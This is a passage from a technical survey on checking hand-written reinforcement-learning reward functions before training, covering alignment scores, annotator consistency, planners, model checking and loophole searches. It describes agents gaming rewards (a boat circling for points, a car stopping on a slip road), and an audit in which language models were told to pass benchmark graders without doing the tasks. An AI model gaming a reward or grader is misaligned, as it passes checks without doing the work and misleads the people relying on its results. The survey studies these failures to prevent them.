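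The three reward functions that scored below 0.5 never produced a landing on the pad, and the three that scored 0.75 or above did so at least 60% of the time. Between 0.6 and 0.75, landing rates ranged from 0% to 100%. These results suggest that a low score is a good reason to reject a function before training, but that a middling score is of little use in predicting how well the function will work.

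The participant with a score of 0.73 set every weight to zero except the one for landing safely. A function that ordered 53% of the pairs correctly and tied the rest would get the same score. Agents trained on the participant's reward may have done badly because such a rare reward is hard to learn from, or because it also rewards safe landings away from the pad. We can't tell which from the score, since it measures agreement and not ease of learning.

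This time a person supplied the comparisons, but that person was one of the researchers. Another stakeholder might have made some of the choices differently. For example, when both landers were going to crash, the researcher preferred the one that crashed quickly and saved fuel to the one that hovered first.

The study also assumed that the eight terms were enough to describe what the expert wanted. That was reasonable here, because the standard Lunar Lander reward uses the same terms and its agents landed on the pad every time. In a new project, the designer doesn't know in advance whether the terms are enough. If one is missing, the designer may not be able to get the score to 1 with any choice of weights.

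The same researchers also had a program fit the eight weights directly to the 148 comparisons, instead of having people adjust them. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 70% of runs, about as often as the agents of participants who saw the score.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty on a set of 1,200 runs, then on smaller sets, and checked whether the functions came out in the same order. They repeated this 50 times for each size and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ:

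| Runs ranked | Pairs of runs | Average τ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

On this evidence, 12 runs are enough for a rough comparison. They ordered about 91% of the pairs of reward functions the same way as the full set did. But some sets of 12 did much worse than average, and 25 runs were considerably more reliable.

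The results from Gran Turismo 7 are less encouraging. In Ma and colleagues' automated reward design system, the score determined which five of the ten reward functions in each round were used to train agents. A vision-language model then compared every pair of trained agents, which added ten comparisons for the next round. In rounds one to four, 0, 10, 20 and 30 comparisons were therefore available for the score.

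To test whether that was enough, Ma and colleagues pooled 400 comparisons from all their runs and drew smaller random sets from them. They then checked how often the reward function with the higher score had also produced the agent that the vision-language model preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. The score was clearly better than guessing only when it used about 100 comparisons or more, so the filter probably did little in the main experiment. The number needed may be higher than 100, because the comparisons used to calculate the scores came from the same pool as those used to test them.

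The contrast with Hungry-Thirsty is smaller than it looks, because 12 ranked runs yield 66 comparisons. The Gran Turismo test was also harder. Its labels came from a model that agreed with people 74% of the time, while the Hungry-Thirsty labels had no errors. The test required the score to predict the results of training, not just match a score from a larger sample. Its agents had also received only a fifth of the usual training, so a good reward function might not yet have produced a good agent.

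The similarity of the reward functions probably mattered too. Only pairs of runs on which two functions disagree can show which function is better. If they disagree on 5% of pairs, 100 comparisons contain about five useful ones. The Gran Turismo functions had similar terms, and after their weights were adjusted, they correlated almost perfectly with the best function.

No fixed number of comparisons will suit every project. A designer can check whether there are enough by leaving out a random third of them, recalculating the scores and seeing whether the same reward function still comes first.

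Rating runs individually can take less effort than comparing them in pairs. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people sort runs into classes from worst to best, and every run in a higher class counts as better than every run in a lower one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* uses a dataset of this kind, in which about 159 ratings per person yielded some 9,900 comparisons. These contain far less information than 9,900 separate judgements, because one careless rating affects every comparison that includes that run.

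### Rewards written without running the environment

Researchers can also use the score to evaluate methods that write reward functions. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to evaluate their method, which builds a reward function from comparisons of imagined runs. They calculated the score on 500 real runs with the same starting state, which they ranked using a reference reward. Each of their three tasks had two reference rewards.

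In one experiment, a language model received the kind of description that a careful stakeholder might write. It either wrote the reward function directly or used the description to answer comparisons:

| Task | Reward written directly | Reward built from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules, first reference | −0.37 | −0.43 |
| Pandemic rules, second reference | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, first reference | 0.27 | 0.85 |
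| Insulin, second reference | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, first reference | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Traffic, second reference | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Comparisons helped a great deal in one case, slightly in three, and not at all in the other two. A score of −0.43 means the reward function put only about 29% of the pairs in the right order, so reversing its sign would have improved it. The description it came from was sensible and detailed, and a reviewer might well have approved it.

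When the reference reward was used instead of the language model to answer 2,000 comparisons, the score for the same pandemic task rose to 0.73. This suggests that the main problem was the language model's answers rather than the imagined runs, perhaps because the description didn't specify exactly how to trade infections against restrictions.

No stakeholder would answer 2,000 questions, but checking a finished reward function takes fewer answers than building one. A team could therefore use a language model to make the many comparisons needed to build the function, then ask a person to make a few dozen to check it.

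### When people disagree with themselves

The score assumes that a person's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using this property to check an annotator's consistency. If a stakeholder prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can match all three answers, because A's return would have to be both higher and lower than C's. A reward function can match at most two, so the best possible score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

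People also change their answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator in one dataset of language-model responses gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they had rated.

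Inconsistent answers limit the score that even a perfect reward function can get. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a person's two answers to the same question are both right or both wrong, and so match, with probability (1 − e)² + e². This equals 0.68 when e is 0.2. A perfect reward function would then agree with 80% of the answers and disagree with 20%, for a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In general, if a person's repeated answers match with probability a, the highest possible score is √(2a − 1).

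People may well be more consistent about robots than about chatbot responses, and almost nobody would change their mind about a crash. But a designer who doesn't know how consistent the stakeholder is can't tell whether 0.6 is a poor score or the best available. Asking the stakeholder some questions twice, a few days apart, would give an estimate of that consistency. Trying to raise the score beyond the ceiling it sets would fit the reward function to the stakeholder's mistakes.

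*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* handles this problem by testing its models only on strong preferences. For reward functions, leaving out the close calls discards much of the information about weights. A passenger who struggles to choose between a trip that is two minutes shorter and one that is slightly smoother has revealed roughly what smoothness is worth to them. It would be better to keep the close calls and report the score on them separately.

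### When stakeholders disagree with each other

Muslimani and colleagues leave rankings by several experts to future work, as does *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. The simplest approach is to calculate one score per stakeholder. Averaging the scores would hide conflicts, since a reward function that scores 1 with passengers and 0 with cyclists has the same average as one that scores 0.5 with both.

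Disagreement between stakeholders also limits how high the average can be. If two stakeholders disagree about a pair, any reward function that ranks it agrees with one and disagrees with the other, so the pair adds nothing to the average. If they disagree about 20% of the pairs, the average can't exceed 0.8.

Combining stakeholders' answers by majority vote can produce a circular ranking even if each person is consistent. Suppose one stakeholder ranks three runs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that matches one stakeholder perfectly would score only 0.33 against the majority.

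The designer should rule out noise before treating a disagreement as a conflict. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of which actions people want from robots, does this by having the same participants answer questions again. If two people each stick to their own answers, they probably want different things. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people who judged robot hand movements mostly agreed with the overall preference. They had seen different samples of the movements, which could explain some of the differences.

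Asking stakeholders to explain their rankings can also reveal criteria that the reward function has no term for, which a score alone would not. In a study for *FARPLS* (2024), participants compared 36 pairs of runs by a robot that picked up and placed objects, and researchers then interviewed them about their criteria.

### Which trajectories to rank

Coverage matters here too, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend using runs that differ in kind. For their study, they trained agents partway on the task metric and picked four runs with low results, four with medium results and four with high results. The clips for Lunar Lander came from agents trained on different reward functions. This is probably better for finding faults, because training on the task metric doesn't push an agent toward another reward's loopholes.

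The mix of easy and hard pairs also affects the score. If the driving example had ten more comparisons between a safe drive and a crash, the score would rise from 0.67 to 0.88, but the reward function would still favour the risky policy over the parked car. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set of pairs.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that agreement on pairs may fail to separate very good reward functions from moderately good ones. They instead start with a policy that imitates the runs people rejected and improve it in small steps until it matches the runs people preferred. In theory, each policy is better than the last, so a good reward function should rank them in that order. In experiments on a grid world and a continuous control task, this method measured the quality of reward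 functions more accurately than existing metrics.

The criticism is fair when every comparison is between a good run and a bad one, because almost any sensible reward function would pass. It applies less to a full ranking, which also compares good runs with each other. The alternative has weaknesses too. It assumes that the preferred runs come from an optimal policy, and its policies all lie between the rejected and preferred behaviour, so they are unlikely to include a loophole that neither contains.

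Even when the set does include a loophole, the score can still be high. Suppose a stakeholder ranks 12 runs and puts one last, such as a boat circling for points. The reward function gives that run the highest return but orders the other 11 perfectly. It gets 11 of the 66 pairs wrong and scores 0.67. With 25 runs, the score would be 0.84, and with 100 runs it would be 0.96. Yet a well-trained agent would choose to circle in all three cases. The designer should therefore also always look at the run with the highest return and ask whether the stakeholders would want it.

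## Can a cheap search find loopholes before the full training run?

Checking the highest-scoring run in a set reveals a loophole only if somebody has already included a run that exploits it. Few stakeholders would think of a boat that circles for points, so few would ask for a rule against it. Requirements engineers have a similar problem with customers, who often leave out wishes that seem too obvious to mention. One remedy is to let customers try a prototype, because people who can't list everything they want may still notice at once that something is missing.

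For a reward function, the equivalent of a prototype is a piece of behaviour. The designer uses an optimiser that needs little compute to search for behaviour with a high return, then shows the stakeholders the results. The search can reduce compute by simplifying the environment or by using a weaker optimiser than the full training run uses. These two methods tend to miss different loopholes.

### Exact planning in a small model

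If a task has few enough states, a computer can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the end of the run, where no reward remains. At each earlier point, it adds the reward for each choice to the best return available afterwards and keeps the choice with the highest total.

A small model of the boat race with a finishing bonus of 28 needs only two choices. The boat can lap the targets in ten steps for a reward of 3, or go to the finish in 40 steps for a reward of 28. At the start of the race, it can also hit each target once on its way to the finish, for a total reward of 31.

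| Steps left | Return for heading to the finish | Return for another lap, then the best choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | Lap |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | Lap |
| 30 | 0 | 9 | Lap |
| 40 | 28 | 3 + 9 = 12 | Finish |
| 50 | 28 | 3 + 28 = 31 | Lap |
| 60 | 28 | 3 + 31 = 34 | Lap |
| 70 | 28 | 3 + 34 = 37 | Lap |
| 80 | 28 | 3 + 37 = 40 | Lap |
| 90 | 28 | 3 + 40 = 43 | Lap |
| 100 (start) | 31 | 3 + 43 = 46 | Lap |

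The highest-reward plan is to circle for 60 steps and then finish, which the acceptance test missed earlier. The planner finds this plan in ten rows of arithmetic, without anyone having to think of it first.

A small model can also leave out a loophole. The hospital robot could collect its arrival reward repeatedly because the ward door let it leave and re-enter. If the designer had modeled the ward as the last stop, that loophole would have disappeared from the model and the planner would have returned an ordinary delivery. Actions that seem pointless, such as waiting, turning back or undoing the last step, are therefore worth keeping in the model.

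The number of states limits how much detail the model can have. Six variables with ten values each give a million states, which is manageable, but twelve give a trillion.

### Checking a rule about the reward

A model checker is a program that explores every state a formal model can reach and tests whether a rule always holds. If the rule fails, the checker can return a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) applies a checker called UPPAAL to the reward function of a simulated car that has to turn left at a junction.

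Gu writes the reward function as an automaton, a set of modes with rules for moving between them. It keeps separate totals for safety, progress and comfort. During normal driving, all three totals rise by 1 per unit of time. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety total falls and the other two stay the same. One of Gu's queries asks whether this rule holds:

*Whenever the car is too close to an obstacle, the weighted sum of the three totals is zero or less.*

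The rule is meant to ensure that progress and comfort can never make up for danger. A counterexample is easy to work out by hand if the totals start at zero and the weights are all 1. The car drives normally for 10 units of time and collects 10 of each reward. It then pulls up too close to another car while its own total is 30, which breaks the rule.

Changing the weights would not help, because any positive weights give the car a positive total after a period of normal driving. The designer has to decide whether the reward or the rule is wrong. Here the rule seems too strict, since it denies the car any credit for the safe part of its drive. A better rule might require the total to fall for as long as the car is too close.

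Checking this second rule would expose another fault in Gu's example automaton, where a collision divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. If the total has already fallen to −50, a collision would raise it to −0.5, which breaks the rule.

Gu's checks showed that the accumulated reward for progress could exceed the punishment for unsafe situations, and Gu used them to choose better weights. The checks took less than 20 seconds, while training with the finished reward function and no other safeguards took about five minutes. Before training, Gu also had the checker look for any safe route to the goal, because without one, no reward function can make the car reach the goal safely. That search took under three seconds.

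These results come from one junction and a model that rounds its quantities to a fixed number of digits. Computing a safe driving strategy also involves an exhaustive search, and in earlier experiments with the same platform, the time this took grew exponentially with the length of the drive. The checker can only report loopholes that break at least one of the rules people gave it.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, call for an automatic framework for validating driving rewards, and Gu suggests that model checking could help build one. The only validation method they found was a set of eight sanity checks by Knox and colleagues, which people carry out by hand. One check is whether the reward function encourages undesired behaviour, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider impractical to determine by hand for something as complex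 as driving. They suggest starting with existing software that generates critical traffic scenarios. Such software usually tests an already trained agent, so using it before training would require a planner to stand in for the agent.

### Showing people hypothetical behaviour

When nobody has written a rule, a person can judge the behaviour directly. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let software invent the behaviour. Their method is for rewards learned by a neural network, but much of it would work for written ones:

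1. An agent moves at random in the environment, and the software learns to predict what each action leads to.
2. The software uses these predictions to compose imaginary trajectories of four kinds: those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, those about which several copies of the reward network disagree most, and those least like anything the person has already seen.
3. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
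4. The software retrains the reward network on these labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied.

The highest-reward trajectories are the most like a prototype, because they show what the reward function currently treats as ideal. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. Reward networks trained by ordinary methods wrongly predicted that it was good to continue past the goal. A person who saw an imaginary trajectory that went past the goal could correct the mistake before any agent acted on it.

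The software also has to keep its inventions believable. It looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is the quantity of interest, such as total reward, p is how likely the trajectory is according to the learned predictions, and λ sets how much realism matters. If λ is too low, a hospital robot might teleport between wards, which tells nobody anything useful. If λ is too high, the search returns only ordinary behaviour. The best setting differed between tasks. In a car-racing game, realistic trajectories worked best, but in the task with the trap, the software had to be free to imagine places the agent had never been.

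In that task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Agents trained by the ordinary methods failed 75% of the time, but the researchers had set up the task so that those methods would rarely encounter the trap. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the person, so its judgments of trajectories were always correct and consistent.

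For a hand-written reward function, the designer can use the highest-return and lowest-return trajectories without training a reward network. If the lowest-return trajectory is a late delivery, and the stakeholders can think of something much worse, a penalty is missing or too small.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward function can also fail in a situation its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

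Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers usually write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β E[G]).

w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w is a guess at the weights the designer wanted. E[G] is the average return, measured with w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each guess.

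The training map has no lava, so guesses that differ only in their weight on lava explain the written reward equally well, and the method cannot infer that weight. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the robot can take a 6-step route across two squares of lava or a 10-step route around them. The written reward gives lava a weight of 0, so the returns are −6 and −10 and the robot crosses the lava. If the true weight might be −100, the return from crossing the lava could be as low as −206, so a robot that chooses the route with the best worst-case return goes around.

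In simple grid worlds, robots that planned this way reliably avoided lava. They did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier's terrain labels instead of the raw sensor readings, because the method then had more trouble finding weights on the raw readings that explained the designer's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep a robot away from a pot of gold. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and has to solve a planning problem repeatedly.

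For validation, the most useful output may be the list of weights that the training environments do not determine. Each can be turned into a question for the stakeholders, such as whether the robot may drive over lava. The same reasoning can identify measurements that the tests did not distinguish. In another version of the grid world, two sensors classified every square of the training map the same way, so a reward based on either would have produced the same behaviour there. On the new map, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass.

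### Searching for environments where the reward misleads

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use this kind of inference to decide what the designer should look at next:

1. The designer writes a reward function that works in one or a few environments.
2. The software estimates which true rewards could explain that choice.
3. It samples many new environments and picks the one that should narrow down the possibilities most.
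4. A planner works out what the agent would do there, and the designer watches.
5. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

The earlier taxi loses 1 point for each minute and 20 for each close pass. If its designer tests the reward only on roads where passing a cyclist closely saves five minutes, the taxi waits behind the cyclist, as it would with a penalty of 10 or 1,000. On a road where the pass saves 30 minutes, the taxi would still wait with a penalty of 1,000, but it would pass with a penalty of 10 or 20. A designer who sees the taxi squeeze past the cyclist on this road can decide whether a penalty of 20 matches what they intended.

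He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution designed reward functions over four rounds. The new environments were either proposed by the method, random, or the most crowded available. The reward functions designed with the method led the car to break the fewest of seven rules on average, including rules against collisions and leaving the road.

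Crowded roads were less useful than one might expect, perhaps because earlier versions of the reward had already dealt with them. The car crashed in one environment that the method found, a fairly empty road with only two other cars. In several other environments, the experts strongly disliked the car's behaviour even though it broke none of the seven rules, and in some of these it only just avoided a collision. A search that only counted broken rules would have missed these cases, so stakeholders need to watch what the search finds.

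The method needs a realistic supply of environments and a fast planner. It has to solve one planning problem for every pair of possible reward and possible environment, and He and Dragan say that running reinforcement learning for each pair would be intractable.

Designers may also find it easier to write rewards for one environment at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers wrote a separate reward for each environment, and software combined them. This took 25.7% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the combined reward led to 43.6% less regret.

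### What a weak optimiser misses

A designer can train a small agent briefly in the full simulator instead of simplifying the world. This may expose loopholes that a simplified world leaves out, but only if a weak agent can find them.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on these proxies. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. The researchers measured each agent's return under both the proxy and the true reward.

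| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID response | Counts health costs too little | No | No |
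| COVID response | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Counts smooth movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five cases, larger networks did worse under the true reward. In four of these, the agent changed its behaviour at a threshold, and the proxy reward rose sharply while the true reward fell.

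In the traffic task with the wrong measure, for example, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the other traffic kept moving quickly but the car's passengers never reached their destination. A designer who tested this proxy with a small network would have seen a car merging normally. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and merging would slow all eleven to 20. If the eleventh car stays put, the average speed is 250/11 = 22.7, so waiting scores higher on the proxy.

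A planner in a very simple model could have found this loophole, because it requires only a choice between merging and waiting. Other loopholes can be found only in the full simulator. Some Riverraid agents, for example, found a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

The true reward fell with only one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. That suggests a search should concentrate on measurements, though nine cases are too few to be sure. Using a larger network is also only one way to make an agent stronger. In Riverraid, the proxy for smooth movement didn't cause problems with larger networks, but it eventually did with longer training.

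The glucose result depends on whose preferences define the true reward. The true reward measured the cost to a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. A patient who cared only about health might have preferred the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even where larger networks did worse. A high correlation on sampled behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise. And because the changes were sudden, a designer can't rely on a gradual decline in small networks as a warning.

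The networks were tiny by today's standards, so the sizes at which they crossed a threshold are weak evidence about current agents. But the general pattern has persisted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but the correlation breaks down once optimisation pushes a model into unfamiliar territory.

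A designer can reduce the risk of missing a loophole by running the search at several strengths and with more than one algorithm, since it's possible to overfit a reward to a single algorithm. Even if the strongest search finds no loopholes, the full training run may still find one.

### Can nearly every reward be exploited?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, however strong the optimiser. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ such that

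J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order of two choices of rooms, though there are ties.

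If the robot can act at random, however, the proxy can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing. Its expected return is 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has an expected return of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

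Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The result doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

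A search therefore can't show that a simplified reward has no wrong comparisons. But many wrong comparisons are harmless, either because training would never lead from one policy to the other or because the difference is tiny. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls this definition too restrictive, and argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold below which the true reward counts as unacceptable. Designers need such a threshold too, to decide which of the problems the search finds are worth fixing.

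### An audit of hand-written graders

The largest test of this kind of search involves programs that grade AI agents on computing tasks. These graders resemble sparse reward functions because they typically check the result of a run and decide whether the agent gets full marks. People usually write them by hand, and developers also use them as rewards in training.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five collections. They told three leading language models to look for ways to pass without doing the task, and hid the graders' code from them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Another model judged which passing runs were cheats, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 tasks it had flagged. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026)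 gives a higher figure of 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. This seems to be a recount of the same audit, because both papers report 3,632 cheating runs.

These figures measure how many graders had a loophole that the models could find when told to look, not how often an agent would cheat in ordinary training. The true share of faulty graders is probably higher, since the models may have missed some loopholes.

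A search can find more loopholes when the model can read the grader's code. On one task, 49 attempts without access missed a loophole that models with access found twice. Zhong and colleagues used this access to compensate for a weaker searcher. In their method, one model reads the grader and tries to cheat, a second repairs the grader, and a third tries to do the task honestly to check that good work still passes. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

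They ran this process with a fairly weak model and then let stronger ones attack the repaired graders. On a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, the success rates of two strong attackers fell from 76% and 61% to 0%. On a more varied set of 77 tasks, the success rate fell only from 39% to 17%, and from 50% to 39% when the attacker also received descriptions of known cheats. The graphics tasks all share one grader, so every repair helped with all of them. Most reward functions are written for a single task, so the second set is probably a better guide to them.

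Letting a weak optimiser read the reward code partly addresses the problem that Pan and colleagues found. A weak optimiser limited to trial and error may miss loopholes that a strong one would find, but reading the code gives it a better chance. Designers can give a language model the reward function and the simulator's code, ask it for behaviour that would earn a high return but that stakeholders would dislike, and run each suggestion to check the return.

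Another low-compute search starts from good behaviour and spoils it. *Veritas* (2026) took the correct solutions to 106 programming tasks and removed one part of each. The hand-written checks still gave full marks on 36 tasks. Another grader compared five totals in a set of transactions but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". The designer of the hospital robot could similarly take a good delivery, change only the patient who receives the medicine, and check that the return falls.

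Repairs can also rule out good behaviour. For the graphics tasks, Zhong and colleagues tested each repair on a single reference solution instead of having a model attempt the task, so some repairs blocked a legitimate programming technique that the reference solution didn't use. A designer who closes a loophole in a reward function should therefore rerun the acceptance tests with several kinds of good behaviour.

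## Which documented failures would these checks have caught?

A check counts as catching a fault only if routine use would have flagged it without knowledge of what the trained agent later did. The rule is strict because hindsight makes it easy to say that a reviewer should have predicted the circling boat. The check must also pass a repaired version of the reward function, because flagging both versions would not help the designer.

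This section uses three verdicts. "Caught" means routine use of the check is enough to reveal the fault. "If imagined" means the check works once somebody thinks of the bad behaviour or happens to include it in the sample. "Missed" means the check would pass the faulty reward or would also flag the repaired one.

Routine use means the following:

- **Reading.** Reviewers have the code, the rules of the environment and a record of what the stakeholders agreed. They add up rewards over time and treat weights as exchange rates.
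- **Tracing.** The designer fills in a row for every term and every requirement, and checks mathematically any term that only guides learning.
- **Acceptance tests.** Each requirement gets a pair of runs, one that meets it and one that doesn't. A few more pairs compare different failures.
- **Reference reward.** The designer compares the reward with the simplest one that states the goal, using a mixture of random and skilled behaviour, and inspects the steps where the two differ most.
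- **Rankings.** A stakeholder ranks about a dozen varied runs.
- **Cheap search.** The designer runs a planner in a small model and a short training run in the full simulator, and a person watches the results.

### The verdicts

The table covers the eight failures from games and robotics and four other cases: the driving rewards that rank a crash above parking, participant P25's reward in Hungry-Thirsty, the traffic reward that measured average speed, and the hand-written walking reward from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. The HumanoidBench reward multiplies terms for posture, forward speed and low effort. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that 9 of 67 policies trained for walking or crawling got more than 75% of the reward needed for success, and that human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two simple policies,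 one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these got similar rewards.

Most of these verdicts are a reconstruction in hindsight. An asterisk marks the few that rest on a check that researchers ran.

| Failure | Reading | Tracing | Acceptance tests | Reference reward | Rankings | Cheap search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle circles its starting point | Caught | Caught | If imagined | Caught | If imagined | Caught |
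| Soccer robot keeps touching the ball | Caught | Caught | If imagined | Caught | If imagined | Caught |
| CoastRunners boat circles in a lagoon | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | If imagined | Caught |
| Arm flips the brick | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Caught |
| Arm uses a grip unsuitable for stacking | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Caught |
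| Arm holds the brick and never stacks it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Driving rewards rank a crash above parking | Caught | Missed | Caught* | If imagined | Caught | Missed |
| P25's agent drinks forever | Caught | Caught | If imagined | Caught | Caught | Caught* |
| Car waits on the slip road | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | If imagined | If imagined | Caught |
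| Gran Turismo agents break the rules | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Missed | Missed* | Caught* |
| Humanoid hops backwards | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Missed | Caught* | Caught |
| Walking robot slides on the ground | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Missed | If imagined | Caught |
| **Caught, out of 12** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **4** | **3** | **11** |

Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly are the easiest to catch. A reviewer could have found the bicycle's flaw by asking whether it can earn the same reward twice, without having to imagine it riding in circles. Tracing would also have worked, because the reward for riding towards the goal is guidance and is not potential-based. In CoastRunners, a simple acceptance test could have compared two boats that hit the same targets, one crossing the finish line and the other stopping just short of it. The game's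 score gives both the same return, so the reward function would have failed the test without anyone having to foresee a boat circling in a lagoon. A comparison with a reference reward would also have worked, but someone would first have had to write a reward for finishing, and the problem would probably have been obvious by then.

The flipped brick would have been harder to catch. A reward for stacked bricks alone gives zero to both a lifted brick and a flipped one, so comparing against that reference would not make the flip stand out. Tracing would flag the grasping term as shaping that is not potential-based, but it would also flag the corrected version. A short training run would probably find the fault, because weak learners are good at finding loopholes that are easier than the task, and flipping a brick is easier than grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues describe the intended movement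 as relatively difficult.

Only the search would catch the case of the arm that never stacked its brick. The reward function ranks complete runs sensibly, and holding the brick earns more reward than trying to stack it only while the arm is still clumsy. An exact planner would also miss this, so catching it depends on the short training run.

The driving rewards show the opposite pattern. A search finds nothing odd because the best policy is to drive safely, but reading the weights as exchange rates exposes the fault. In the CARLA reward, for example, wrecking the car loses as much reward as 0.02 millimetres of progress earns. A trace table would miss the fault, because it would show a collision term and somebody who wanted it. It would also show no source for the term's weight, but that would not count as a catch, since most weights in these papers came from trial and error.

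For the car on the slip road, the catch comes from the planner, since small networks merged normally.

Gran Turismo is one of the few cases where researchers used the checks during design. When Ma and colleagues used an alignment filter without human feedback, seven of ten final agents still broke the limits, though a larger set of comparisons might have prevented this. When a person also watched the best briefly trained agent in each round and commented on it, none of the ten final agents broke the limits. The researchers trained the same number of agents in both versions, so the improvement seems to have come from the comments.

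On HumanoidBench, raters' judgements of whether the robot had done its task correlated only weakly with the hand-written reward (0.26, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.47). The ranking check therefore catches this mismatch, but it required a lot of training because the clips came from fully trained policies. Comparison with a reference reward could not have caught the problem, since this reward is the reference.

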